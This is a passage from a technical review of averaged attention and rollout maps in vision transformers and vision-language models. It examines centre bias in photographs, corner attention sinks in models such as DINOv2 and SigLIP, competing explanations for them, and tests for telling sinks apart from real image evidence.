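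With tens of thousands of images, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so the size of a difference matters more than its p-value. The resampling also measures only the variation that comes from the choice of images. Another training run of the same network might produce different attention patterns, which adding more images can't reveal.

### Image sizes and crops

Averaging patch by patch requires every map to have the same grid. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, resized all images to 224 by 224 pixels before averaging their attention. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), which averaged attention over a dataset to get a baseline for single images, kept only the 640 by 640 pixel images, which were 86% of the total. Dropping images is cleaner if their size is unrelated to their content. But if most landscapes are wide and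 most portraits are tall, dropping images changes the mix of subjects in the dataset.

The alternative is to convert the finished maps to a common grid. Each new cell gets a share of the value of every old cell it overlaps, in proportion to the area of overlap. This keeps the total at 1 but can dilute a sharp peak. For example, if a corner patch on a 16 by 16 grid has an enrichment of 4 and its neighbours have 1, converting the map to a 14 by 14 grid lowers the corner to 3.3.

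The size of the border also depends on the grid. The outermost ring of patches makes up 27% of a 14 by 14 grid but only 16% of a 24 by 24 grid. Enrichment divides by the number of patches, which corrects for the ring's smaller area, but the ring still covers a narrower strip of the image. Comparing strips of equal width, such as the outer tenth of the image, would be fairer.

Cropping causes a different problem, because the edge of the model's input may not be the edge of the photograph. A common procedure shrinks the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps only the central 224 by 224 square. For a photograph with sides in the ratio 3:2, this discards almost half the picture. *GeoSEAN* (2026) compared rollout maps with boxes around objects in the original images, and treated their alignment as approximate for this reason. Anyone averaging object positions alongside attention has to resize and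 crop the boxes or outlines in the same way as the images.

### Subjects in the centre of photographs

People tend to put the subject of a photograph in the middle, as *Corner Cases* (2025) notes, and testing on central crops takes advantage of this. This tendency is stronger in some datasets than in others. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) zoomed in on nine positions in each image and measured how well classifiers could do at each. The centre was best in all six datasets. On four of them, including ImageNet, the worst position was about 1 to 5 points below the centre. The gap was about 25 points on ImageNet-A and 23 on ObjectNet, two datasets designed to be difficult.

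This can make a model appear to behave differently on two datasets when it doesn't. Suppose the model gives the central quarter of the patches 60% of its attention when the object is there, and 15% otherwise. If 80% of the objects in one dataset are central, the central patches will average 51% of the attention, an enrichment of 2.0. If 50% are central in another dataset, they will average 38%, an enrichment of 1.5. The difference comes entirely from where the objects are in the photographs. Averaging the object outlines in each dataset and plotting them beside the attention maps would show this.

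*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) averaged attention maps over a random part of ImageNet-22k. It used a version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, with four register tokens, and averaged the last-layer attention of the class token and each register. Most of the averages showed a broad bright patch around the centre, which the paper attributes to the dataset's images mostly showing single objects. One register's average was brighter near the border, even though it came from the same images, so the position of the subjects can't explain all the differences between tokens.

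The model itself can also favor the center of an image. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) gives an example from CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. The class token's last-layer attention focused on a table in the middle, while the patch tokens still attended to a bottle and a socket nearer the edge. An average of the class token's maps would look central whether photographers centered their subjects or the model favored the center, so the average alone is not enough to separate the two causes.

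### Border attention in four vision-language models

In *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026) measured positional preferences in vision-language models, which generate text from an image and a text prompt. In these models, a vision transformer processes the image patches, and an adapter turns the results into visual tokens for a language model. The study averaged the raw attention weights from generated text tokens to visual tokens, so the results are neither rollout maps nor maps of a class token's attention.

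They used 1,800 image-question pairs from the Visual-CoT dataset. For each pair, they recorded the attention each image patch received at every layer and head, averaged it over the generated tokens, and rescaled the values within the image. For models whose grid depends on the image's shape, they converted all maps to the most common grid by area-weighted averaging. They then calculated the enrichment of the outermost ring of patches, of all the patches inside it, and of each individual patch.

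| Source of the map | border ring | inside the ring | most enriched patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 1.20 | 0.92 | 6.64, top left |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.18 | 0.95 | 2.29, bottom left |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 1.50 | 0.82 | 7.79, top right |
| Nemotron-Omni | 1.43 | 0.87 | 3.86, top right |
| Regions marked by people | 0.53 | 1.14 | 1.87, not on the border |

The last row comes from boxes that human annotators drew around the regions they considered important for answering each question. The annotators marked border patches about half as often as expected from an even spread, whereas all four models gave them more than an even share. For every model, the most enriched patch was in a corner, though not always the same corner.

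The border result doesn't depend only on the corners, at least for InternVL3.5, which has a fixed 16 by 16 grid. Even if all four of its corners had the maximum enrichment of 2.29, the other 56 patches in the ring would still average 1.10. The table has no error bars, but chance seems unlikely to put the maximum in a corner in all four models. The sizes of the maxima are harder to compare because the models' grids differ and regridding can weaken a peak.

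These averages do not show that the models overlook the relevant regions. A model could send a fixed share of its attention to a corner in every image and use the rest to locate the relevant object. Border patches might also hold information from elsewhere in the image by the time they reach the language model.

Berger and colleagues also tested whether moving attention to the centre would help. Their training method, Self-Saliency, rewards Qwen3-VL for attending to the regions that its written reasoning mentions. In one comparison, they replaced those regions with a fixed rectangle in the middle of every image and kept the rest of the training the same.

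| Training | mean score on 25 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Same training without an attention reward | 63.47 |
| Reward for attending to a central rectangle | 63.39 |
| Reward for attending to regions named in the question | 63.33 |
| Self-Saliency | 64.26 |

Rewarding central attention did not help. The score differed by 0.08 points from that of the model without an attention reward, far less than the uncertainty in either score, which is roughly 0.3 points when combining the standard errors reported for the individual benchmarks. A fixed rectangle is a crude target, and the reward covered only two heads in one layer, so other ways of reducing border attention might still help. But the experiment shows that bringing attention closer to the average human pattern is not enough to improve the answers.

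In the same two heads, Self-Saliency moved attention away from the corners, mostly to the rest of the border and partly to the centre. This visibly changed the average map, but the share of these heads' attention inside the mentioned regions stayed at 46.2% when the researchers ran the models from before and after training on the same text. Across all heads in that layer, the share rose slightly, from 61.2% to 62.1%.

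### Average maps of individual heads

Nozawa and colleagues averaged attention from the class token to the patches, which is closer to the usual setting for rollout. They averaged each head in the last layer of each model separately over the ImageNet-1k validation set. This is still raw attention from a single layer, but keeping the heads separate shows preferences that would cancel out if a head favouring the left were averaged with one favouring the right.

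They first compared four publicly available models: DeiT III, trained on labels; CLIP, trained on captions; and DINOv2 with and without registers, trained on images alone. The averages for DeiT III, CLIP and plain DINOv2 contained isolated bright patches, which they identified as artefacts, while those for DINOv2 with registers were cleaner. The models differed in training data, patch size and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate any one cause.

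Their second comparison is better controlled. They trained a large vision transformer with registers from scratch on ImageNet-1k, using the DINOv2 method alone or with one or both of two additions. The first teaches selected heads to represent a random box within the image, and the second teaches them to represent everything outside that box.

With the original method, nearly all heads concentrated on the centre. The first addition spread them over different parts of the image. The second produced some heads that avoided the centre, but also a single very bright patch in the top-left corner. With both additions, the corner patch disappeared. The four models had the same architecture and processed the same validation images, so the way a model is trained can evidently create or prevent the bright corner.

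They used entropy to measure how far the heads had specialised. The mean entropy of the individual heads fell from 0.884 with the original method to 0.749 with both additions, while the entropy of the map averaged over heads fell only from 0.927 to 0.917. The individual heads had become more concentrated on average, but together they still covered most of the image. A map that averages the heads, as standard rollout does at every layer, would show little of this change.

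Without further training, the specialised model separated objects from their background better than the original model, with a mean IoU of 67.3% against 63.7% on ImageNet images. Its classification accuracy was slightly lower, at 81.8% against 82.6%. The original model's preference for the centre may therefore suit ImageNet classification, where one large object usually sits near the middle.

### Published comparisons of averaged rollout maps

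Few published studies seem to compare averaged rollout maps between datasets. The closest is *A multimodal vision transformer for interpretable fusion of functional and structural neuroimaging*, which compared brain scans of people with schizophrenia and healthy controls. It made an attention map for each person and ran a t-test at every voxel (a 3D pixel) to find where the groups differed. Averaging by position makes more sense here than for photographs because preprocessing aligns the scans so that each position holds roughly the same anatomy in everyone.

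The paper calls its maps rollout, but its printed formula averages the attention weights over heads and layers and never multiplies the layers together. If the code followed the formula, the maps leave out the indirect paths that rollout is meant to capture. The published group comparison uses a p-value threshold of 0.02. The model cuts each scan into 512 blocks, so about ten blocks would pass by chance unless the analysis corrected for the number of tests.

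*Generalizable and explainable deep learning for brain MRI* averaged maps within each of four groups of people, scanned in different studies, and compared the results. It computed the maps from the gradients of a convolutional network. The averages looked similar in all four groups, and the paper suggests that the network may have learned general features of the brain instead of peculiarities of one dataset. That is plausible, but the comparison was by eye, and a bias built into the network would also make the averages look alike.

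*V1T* (2023) used true rollout maps from a vision transformer trained to predict the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of mice. It compared maps across five animals without averaging them by position. The researchers expected bright centres because they had positioned the screen so that the middle of each picture fell where the recorded neurons respond. To measure smaller shifts, they calculated each map's centre of mass, which is the average position of the patches weighted by their attention. The centre of mass correlated moderately with the position of the mouse's pupil, which an average map for each animal would have hidden.

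## Corner attention: which models show it and why

Averaged maps can show that a model attends heavily to a corner, but not why. Researchers have offered three explanations. Corner attention may come from the positional embeddings. It may be a side effect of models storing information about the whole image in patches they don't otherwise need. Or a head may put its attention there when it has nothing useful to gather. More than one could be right, because the first explains where the attention collects and the other two explain what it does.

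### Early reports

The earliest published hints of corner attention are vague. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) shows rollout and Grad-CAM maps in an appendix and mentions "spurious attention regions" in an image that the model classified as a centipede. The remark seems to be about the Grad-CAM maps and doesn't give the regions' location.

*RaViTT* (2023) is more relevant because its maps come from rollout. It compared a standard vision transformer with a version that uses random tokens, and circled spikes in the standard model's maps that were unrelated to the class. But the maps cover only images that the random-token version classified correctly and the standard model didn't, so they don't show how common such spikes are when the standard model is right. The paper doesn't mention corners either.

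Later in 2023, *Vision Transformers Need Registers* counted how often the token at each position of DINOv2's grid was an artefact, meaning that it had an unusually long vector. These tokens were more common near the border than in the centre. The count is based on vector length, not attention, and the result covers the whole border, not just the corners. Some later papers describe the finding more specifically. *DEX-AR* (2026), a method for explaining vision-language models, cites it for artefacts in low-information areas "such as corners or plain walls".

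The clearest evidence about corners dates from 2026. It includes the averaged maps by Nozawa and colleagues and by Berger and colleagues, and *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers*, an unreviewed web post that compares five models. All three used raw attention, so the published evidence for corner attention in rollout maps is mostly indirect.

### Fixed corners and moving patches

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives far more attention than other tokens but carries little information. For the first property, it gives a rule from earlier work, which counts a token as a sink if its column in the attention matrix sums to more than τ times the average column sum, which is 1. One study set τ at 1,000. No token in ViT-Base could reach that threshold, because each column has 197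 weights of at most 1, so image models need a much lower one.

*Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* instead divides the largest column sum by the median column sum and calls the result the concentration. For example, suppose a model has 256 patches and a class token, and four patches share 80% of all attention equally. Each of the four gets 20%, and if the other 253 tokens split the rest evenly, each gets 0.079%. The concentration is then about 253.

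The post reports the following for its five models:

| Model | where the strongest sinks are | highest concentration | same place in every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 2 by 2 block of patches at the top left | 292 | yes |
| Depth Anything V2 | the same block | 200 | yes |
| SigLIP | four patches at the bottom left | 353 | yes |
| CLIP | class token, and a few patches in the middle layers | 110 | no, the patches vary |
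| DiT | no stable location | 3.7 | no |

Depth Anything V2 estimates how far away things are in a photograph. Its developers started from DINOv2 and retrained all the weights, but the sinks stayed in the same place. SigLIP, like CLIP, learns to match images with captions. DiT is a diffusion transformer, which generates images by removing noise step by step.

A fixed corner sink therefore stands out in a map averaged over many images, while CLIP's bright patches mostly average out. In a single heat map, the two can look alike, and a bright patch may not be a sink. In DeiT-Tiny, a very small vision transformer, *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* found that the last layers' attention drifted into the background and that rollout also accumulated noise from the early layers.

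Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, independently found fixed sinks in SigLIP while debugging a robot controller. SigLIP cuts the image from each of the robot's three cameras into a 16 by 16 grid. When they plotted the raw attention from the tokens that produce the robot's movements, the same few cells were bright for every camera in every frame. One cell, labeled (12, 1), received up to 29% of the attention on one camera's image, an enrichment of 74. If the label gives the row and column, the cell is near the left edge but a few patches above the corner. Either the location varies between versions of SigLIP, or "bottom left" is a loose description.

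### How a corner sink forms in DINOv2

Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry without Position?*, show how positional embeddings can direct attention to a fixed place. Let x_i be the content of the token at position i and p_i its positional embedding, and let M combine the query and key matrices. Leaving out a constant factor, the attention score between tokens i and j before the softmax is

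(x_i + p_i)ᵀ M (x_j + p_j) = x_iᵀMx_j + x_iᵀMp_j + p_iᵀMx_j + p_iᵀMp_j

The last term doesn't depend on the image, so a position whose embedding p_j gives a high value with nearly every p_i will attract attention whatever the image shows. The formula leaves out normalisation and applies directly only to the first layer, because later layers receive tokens that already mix content and position.

Attending by position is normal and probably useful. *AttentionViz* (2023) found heads in layers 3 and 4 of a vision transformer that attend to all patches in the same row or column, and another pattern in which patches attend to the left. With a sink, however, most tokens attend to the same place regardless of their own position.

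In DINOv2, the four patches in the top-left block have unusual positional embeddings. The average cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, is 0.97, compared with 0.68 for other patches. They are also 1.42 times as long. To test whether the embeddings cause the sink, the post's experiment exchanged them with those of patches in the centre:

| | attention at corner | attention at centre | corner norm | centre norm |
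|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.3 | 1.0 | 452.3 | 14.8 |
| Embeddings swapped | 1.7 | 79.8 | 14.2 | 439.9 |

Almost all the attention moved with the positional embeddings, and so did the large norms (a norm is the length of a token's vector). Setting all the positional embeddings to zero removed the sinks. The post gives no unit for the attention figures, but they are probably percentages, which would fit the reported concentrations.

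This is strong evidence that the embeddings determine where the sink forms in the trained network. But training also produced the embeddings, so the experiment doesn't show why these four became unusual or whether the model benefits from having a sink. The swap exchanged only positions, so finding out whether content matters would take a separate test, such as an image with an object in the top-left corner.

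The sink then develops over several layers, which the post numbers from 0. The four tokens start with a cosine similarity of 0.88 to one another, which falls to 0.45 by layer 2 as they take in image content. Attention to them adds similar vectors to all four, and by layer 8 their similarity has risen to 0.93, while their similarity to the other tokens has fallen from 0.82 to 0.19. In layer 8, the feed-forward network raises their norm from 7.78 to 407. Blocking attention at the four positions in layers 0 to 3 prevented 98% of this jump.

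The post gives inconsistent figures for the size of the jump. It puts the final ratio of sink norms to other tokens' norms at 48 in some places and 407 in another, while the swap table implies about 31. The 407 looks like a slip, since it is the norm itself in the layer-by-layer figures. The inconsistency doesn't affect the swap result, but it makes the precise numbers less reliable.

### Does a large norm attract attention?

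One explanation of sinks is that tokens with large norms produce distinctive keys, which attract attention. The post tested this in layer 9 of DINOv2. Swapping key directions between sinks and other tokens moved 99% of the attention, whereas swapping key lengths changed it by less than 2%. Multiplying the norms of other tokens by 50 didn't draw attention to them.

The results on length make sense because the network normalises each token before computing its key, so making a token 50 times longer barely changes its key. In this layer, the sinks' keys were only 7% longer than the others, so swapping their lengths could not have changed much. The keys differed much more in direction, with a cosine to the queries of 0.81 for sinks and 0.08 for other tokens.

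The jump in norm may still play a part. When a network adds a vector of length 400 to a token of length 8, the result points almost exactly in the direction of the added vector, so the step that makes the token long also changes its direction, and therefore its key. The four sinks had a cosine of 1.000 with one another after the jump, and the post links this alignment to the high concentrations that followed. The post also reports that attention started to gather at the corner from layer 0, well before the jump, so the feed-forward network can't have started the process, but it may account for much of the sink's final strength.

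In other models, too, high attention and large norms do not always occur together. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found a patch in DINOv2-Large that dominated the attention map but did not have an unusually large norm. They recommend using "artefact" for odd patterns in a map and "outlier" only for tokens with large norms.

### Why the other models differ

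In CLIP, the main sink is the class token. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* traces this to the class token's learned initial vector. Setting this vector to zero removed 99% of the attention to the class token, while removing the token's positional embedding changed that attention by 0.5%.

A few patches briefly overtake the class token in the middle layers. They attend mainly to one another and have nearly identical vectors, with cosines of 0.996 to 0.999. In the last layer, the class token attends to them 56.5 times as much as to ordinary patches, so they would be very bright in a raw map. However, setting two, four or eight of them to zero left CLIP's zero-shot accuracy (how often it picks the right caption for an image) between 54.00% and 54.69%, compared with 54.19% for the intact model.

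The post concludes that these patches are places to put surplus attention. Because the softmax makes every row sum to 1, a head must distribute its attention even when no token is relevant. It can do so with little effect on the output by attending to a token with a small value vector. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* contains supporting evidence from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. The outlier patches were clearly visible in the keys and queries but not in the values, so attention to them may pass on very little.

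The post doesn't report how many images the ablation used, and classification can still work without information that the class token also holds. Tasks that need accurate information about each patch, such as outlining objects, might be more sensitive to the ablation. In vision-language models, *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports a similar result for models with full attention. Removing an image sink barely changed the answers, and its attention moved to a sink in the text instead of the relevant object.

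SigLIP, unlike CLIP, has no class token, and the post argues that this is why its sinks form on patches. That can't be a complete explanation, because DINOv2 has a class token and still develops corner sinks. Blocking attention to the corner sinks reduced their norms by 80% in DINOv2 but increased them by 12.5% in SigLIP.

The evidence for a positional cause in SigLIP is stronger. Larchenko and colleagues found that the positional embedding of cell (12, 1) had a norm of 313, compared with a mean of 22. They gave the brightest cells the average embedding of their neighbours and moved the original embeddings to register tokens. The maps then followed objects and the robot's grippers. They had also made several other changes to the model and didn't test them separately, so the new embeddings may not account for all the improvement.

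DiT has almost no sinks. It multiplies the output of each attention and feed-forward step by a small learned factor before adding it to the tokens, and the post suggests that this stops a sink from reinforcing itself. This is plausible, but the post reports no experiment that removes the factors. DiT also has to produce an output for every patch, which might keep training from turning a few of them into sinks.

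In experiments by Nozawa and colleagues, changing only the training method created or removed a bright corner patch in the same network. This is evidence against the post's generalisation that architecture, not the training objective, determines the mechanism. The network had register tokens, so registers did not prevent the corner patch in that case.

### The storage explanation

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* proposes that large models recognise patches with little useful information and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. Most of the evidence comes from DINOv2-giant, a 40-layer model. Its final patch tokens mostly had norms below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150, the paper's cutoff for outliers. These outliers began to stand out around layer 15 and appeared only after a third of the training. Among six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had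 them.

The outliers tended to occur on patches that looked very similar to their four neighbours, such as those in a plain background. To find out what information the outliers held, the researchers trained linear models, called probes, to predict a token's position, the pixels of its patch, and the class of the image from that token alone.

| Test | ordinary patch | outlier patch | class token |
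|---|---|---|---|
| Position, accuracy (%) | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Position, mean error in patches | 0.79 | 5.09 | – |
| Pixels, reconstruction error | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| Image class, ImageNet (%) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Image class, aircraft (%) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Image class, cars (%) | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

The outliers had lost information about their own patch and gained information about the whole image. The aircraft results are especially convincing because a patch of sky can't show what model an aircraft is. If a background token identifies the model, that information must have come from elsewhere.

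A probe shows that information is present in a token, but not that the network uses it later. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* supports its explanation by adding register tokens, which took over the large norms and much of the information about the image. This is good evidence that the registers replaced the outliers, but it is harder to establish whether the model retrieves the information they hold. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) found that register tokens were more closely related to high-level concepts, while outlier patches more often held information about structure and texture, so the two aren't exact equivalents.

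Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the probing on more models, taking the 2% of tokens with the largest norms as outliers.

| Model | ordinary patch, ImageNet accuracy | outlier patch, ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-giant | 50.04% | 68.33% |
| OpenCLIP-Base | 59.22% | 69.48% |
| DeiT III, medium | 69.18% | 78.96% |
| DINOv2-small | 55.61% | 57.00% |

DINOv2-small has no real outliers, so its difference is small, as the storage explanation predicts. The other results show that the effect is not limited to very large models. OpenCLIP-Base had at least as many outliers as the much larger OpenCLIP-Huge. The original paper also reported outliers in base-sized OpenCLIP and DeiT III models and suggested that training method matters as well as size.

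The storage explanation attributes outliers near the border to photographers' habit of centring the subject, which leaves more plain background at the edges. This explains a general preference for the border quite well, but not why DINOv2's sinks would be at the top left and SigLIP's at the bottom left, because photographs don't generally have more background in one of these corners than in the others. It also doesn't explain why a sink would stay in place when the corner contains something interesting.

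In DINOv2, the outliers were also more common in some columns than in others, forming vertical stripes. The stripes arose because the training code shrank the grid of positional embeddings from 16 by 16 to 7 by 7 without smoothing it first, so some embeddings received larger updates than others. With smoothing, the stripes disappeared, but outliers were still more common at the border. This also suggests that the way positional embeddings are trained affects where outliers form.

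### Artefacts tied to position

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, reached a conclusion closer to the positional explanation. They studied grid-like patterns in the final tokens, mostly in base-sized models, and found them in small and base models that had no extremely large norms. They did three experiments:

- They ran DINOv2 on an input of zeros, so that the patches differed only in their positional embeddings. The output contained patterns similar to those from real images.
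- They examined a DINOv2 model trained without positional embeddings and found no such patterns.
- They ran a model on the frames of a video, and the patterns stayed in roughly the same place while the scene changed.

The patches in the zero-input experiment differed only in position, so the resulting pattern could depend only on position. The experiment is informative because this pattern resembled the one in real images, although the researchers judged the resemblance by eye.

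They also measured how strongly the tokens depended on position, using a coefficient from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation). It was 0.44 for DINOv2, 0.34 for DeiT III and 0.11 for CLIP. The low value for CLIP fits the finding that its bright patches move with the image. For the part of each token that stayed the same across different crops of an image, the values were lower, at 0.22, 0.06 and 0.08.

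Shi and colleagues tested position-dependence differently. They took two overlapping crops of the same image, so that identical pixels received different positional embeddings, and compared the tokens for the shared area. With the smallest shift, the cosine similarity was 0.98 for DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, which doesn't have the outliers, and 0.68 for both DINOv2 and CLIP. Since CLIP matched DINOv2 here, this test and the coefficient of Yang and colleagues seem to measure different things. The crops also had slightly different surroundings, which may have lowered the similarity.

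These measurements show that position can leave a lasting pattern in a model's tokens, which makes a positional cause for corner sinks more plausible, but none of them is specific to corners or to attention. Yang and colleagues call positional embeddings the main source of the artefacts but say the underlying reason is unclear. They found artefacts with all three types of positional embedding they examined.

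### Where the explanations conflict

The post presents its findings as a correction to the usual explanation of sinks, and it does disagree with that explanation about the role of norms. But the storage explanation is based mainly on DINOv2-giant, while the post appears to use DINOv2-base, and the two models may well have different kinds of bright patches.

The position probe supports this. If the outliers in DINOv2-giant were always in one 2 by 2 block, a probe that always predicted the same cell in that block would be right in a quarter of cases, with an average error of 0.85 patches. The actual accuracy was 22.8%, with an average error of 5.09 patches, so many outliers must have been elsewhere. By contrast, Baxevanakis and colleagues report 100% accuracy for outliers in PVT, a vision transformer that merges patches between stages. A fixed sink would produce this result, because the probe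 would only have to learn one position.

Sources disagree about whether the base-sized DINOv2 has outliers. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* found them only in DINOv2-Large and above, and Baxevanakis and colleagues also found none in the base model. The post, however, reports norms above 450 at the corner, compared with about 15 in the centre. The layer measured may explain the difference. The two papers measured norms at the end of the network, while the post's largest figures come from layer 9 (presumably numbered from 0 to 11), and the norms could fall again before the output. Image resolution and the choice of checkpoint (the saved weights) could also matter.

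Two results on CLIP also seem to conflict. Outlier patches in OpenCLIP-Base contain more information about the image class than ordinary patches do, but zeroing the bright patches in the post's CLIP model didn't reduce accuracy. Both would be true if the patches hold a copy of information that the class token already has. The patches would then store class information, but the model would need it less than the word "storage" suggests.

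*ElasticDino* (2026) treats the leakage of global information into patches and the artefacts from positional embeddings as separate problems. In vision-language models, it also matters where a sink begins. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) found that some sinks in LLaVA-v1.5-7B pass from the vision transformer into the language model, while others first appear in the language model. *When Sinks Help or Hurt* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. The corner peaks that Berger and colleagues found could have either origin.

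### What would decide between them

The disagreement about DINOv2-Base should be easy to settle by recording the norm and column sum of every token in every layer of one checkpoint, at more than one resolution. The same measurements on the large and giant models would show whether fixed corner sinks and moving outliers can occur together.

Swapping positional embeddings in DINOv2-giant would test the positional explanation more directly. If the outliers move with the embeddings, position determines their location in the giant model as well. If they stay on plain background, the storage explanation correctly describes which patches become outliers.

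Probing the four corner tokens in DINOv2-Base would show whether a fixed sink also stores information about the image. Their cosine of 1.000 with one another doesn't rule this out, because two vectors of length 452 can differ by a vector of length 14, almost as long as an ordinary token, and still have a cosine that rounds to 1.000. A probe might find useful information in that difference, or in how the tokens vary between images.

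Testing whether the model uses this information would require replacing the corner tokens with those from a different image while keeping their norm and main direction. If classification and object outlining stayed equally accurate, the sink would probably be only a place for surplus attention. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies the neurons that create large norms and edits their activations. A related test could apply this method to the feed-forward network in layer 8 of DINOv2-Base to show how much of the corner attention remains without the jump in norm.

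## Deciding whether a bright corner is an artefact

We call a bright corner an artefact if its brightness doesn't come from what the image shows there. A corner can be bright because an attention sink forms there regardless of the image, or because it contains a text label that the model uses as evidence. A sink can also contain evidence, so we need to check separately why the patch is bright and whether the model's answer depends on its pixels. Misplaced register tokens can also fill the top-left squares of a map, so it is worth ruling out a coding error first.

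### What rollout does to a sink

A simplified calculation shows how rollout can turn a moderate sink into the only bright patch. It assumes that in every layer, each other token gives a corner patch a share q of its head-averaged attention, and that the corner patch attends only to itself. Real sinks vary between layers and tokens, and the calculation ignores what the tokens contain.

Let s_l be the corner's share in the rollout row of any other token after l layers. With the usual equal split between attention and the residual connection, this token takes q/2 from the corner patch and 1 − q/2 from itself and the remaining tokens. The corner's own row stays entirely on the corner. This gives

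s_l = q/2 + (1 − q/2) s_(l−1)

Since s_0 = 0, the share that lies elsewhere shrinks by a factor of 1 − q/2 in each layer. After L layers, the corner has

s_L = 1 − (1 − q/2)^L

For q = 0.1 and L = 12, this is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, even though no other token gives the corner more than 10% of its attention in any layer. With 24 layers it would be 71%.

The result depends heavily on the sink's own row. If the corner patch attends in the same way as all the other tokens, its token fills up with content from the rest of the image, and attention to it leads back to many patches. Its rollout share then stays near 10%. More generally, if the sink gives itself a weight p and divides the rest among the other tokens, its share is

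q / (q + 1 − p) × [1 − (1 − (q + 1 − p)/2)^L]

| Sink's weight on itself (p) | rollout share for q = 0.1 and L = 12 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 36% |
| 1 | 46% |

The formula also works for a group of sinks if q is the group's total share. The patch sinks in CLIP's middle layers attend mainly to one another, so the group is close to the bottom row of the table in the layers where those sinks persist.

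In the 46% case, the remaining 54% is spread over the other 196 tokens, which is 0.28% each if the spread is even. On a colour scale from zero to the largest value, each of those tokens reaches only 0.6%, so the image looks dark except for the corner. Even a patch with five times that share would reach only 3%.

A dark map therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the object. The corner may also contribute little to the output, since earlier work summarised in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* found that sinks have values near zero. But the same calculation applies to a label that every token has good reason to attend to, so the map alone can't distinguish a sink from such a label.

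### Column sums and token norms

The simplest check is the average weight in the corner patch's column of each layer's attention matrix, before rollout combines the matrices. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) uses this average as its measure of sink strength. In ViT-Base, evenly spread attention would give 0.5%. The average is roughly q, and together with the corner's weight on itself it predicts the corner's rollout share. If the actual share is far from the prediction, the sink's strength probably varies a lot between layers, or the code has a mistake.

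The same paper also defines a sink more strictly, requiring every token to give the sink at least 1 − ε of its attention. The average is more useful here because a corner that receives 10% can dominate a rollout map, yet it would meet the stricter definition only if ε were at least 0.9.

*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* found that the class token's attention identifies sinks more clearly than the column average does. It counts a patch as a sink if the class token attends to it more than to itself. That rule helps find sinks but is less suitable for separating them from evidence, because the class token may also attend strongly to a patch it needs for the classification. Comparing the class token's row with the patches' rows is a better test. The corner behaves like a sink if nearly all the patches attend strongly to it, and is more likely to be evidence if only the class token does.

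Token norms should also be recorded at every layer, because a measurement taken one layer before the jump in DINOv2's corner tokens would have missed it. *Tango* (2026) reports that in SigLIP a few tokens already have very large norms when the model adds the positional embeddings. The residual connection carries this difference in norm to later layers, while each normalisation step temporarily removes it. The norms therefore have to be measured before normalisation, starting directly after the positional embeddings are added.

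The vectors' individual entries can also be informative. Larchenko and colleagues found that one entry accounted for most of the length of the outlying positional embedding in their robot controller.

A high column average with a large norm at a fixed position supports the sink explanation. Ordinary norms don't rule it out, because CLIP's sinks showed no jump in norm. A high column average alone could still come from a label.

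### Blank, noise and unrelated images

The next step is to run the model on images that can't contain the suspected evidence and compare the corner's unscaled share in those images with its share in the original.

If a corner is bright in the map of a blank image, the brightness must come from the corner's position, because every patch has the same content. Yang and colleagues' test of DINOv2 on an input of zeros used the same logic. Several colours are worth trying, since black may have its own meaning, as in X-rays. But a blank image is unlike anything in the training data, and with nothing else to attend to, a model might give high attention to a position that would get little in a photograph. A useful second test is to average the maps from many random noise images, which have differences between patches but no objects.

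Unrelated real images are the best of the three. If the corner has 46% of the total in chest X-rays and about the same in holiday photographs, we don't need anything in the X-rays to explain its brightness. More images from the same dataset can't replace this test, because scanner marks and labels are often in the same corner of every image.

If the corner is dark in the unrelated images, that is only weak evidence of real content, because a sink can appear in a corner in one image and somewhere else in the next. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) examined tokens with a few extremely large entries. These tokens often attract attention, and in large versions of CLIP and DINOv2 they fell on different patches in each of four images.

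### Moving the content

Flipping or rotating the image tests whether a bright corner depends on position or content. A horizontal flip moves the content of the top-left patch to the top right. If the bright spot stays at the top left, it depends on position. If it moves with the content, either the model uses that content or a sink tends to form on patches of that kind. Measuring the share at both corners is better than judging by eye, since a very bright sink can hide a smaller effect that follows the content.

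The model may not recognise a mirrored label, so the spot can disappear even if it was not a sink. Swapping the pixels of the corner patch with those of a plain background patch avoids this and leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

Another option is to shift the image. The shift should be a multiple of the patch size, or every patch will contain a new mixture of pixels. Even then, the class score may change for reasons unrelated to the corner. *Lost in Translation* (2024) shows examples in which small horizontal shifts greatly changed the probability that a DINOv2 classifier gave to the correct class, black widow spider. The shift test is therefore better for showing where the bright spot goes than for measuring how much the corner matters.

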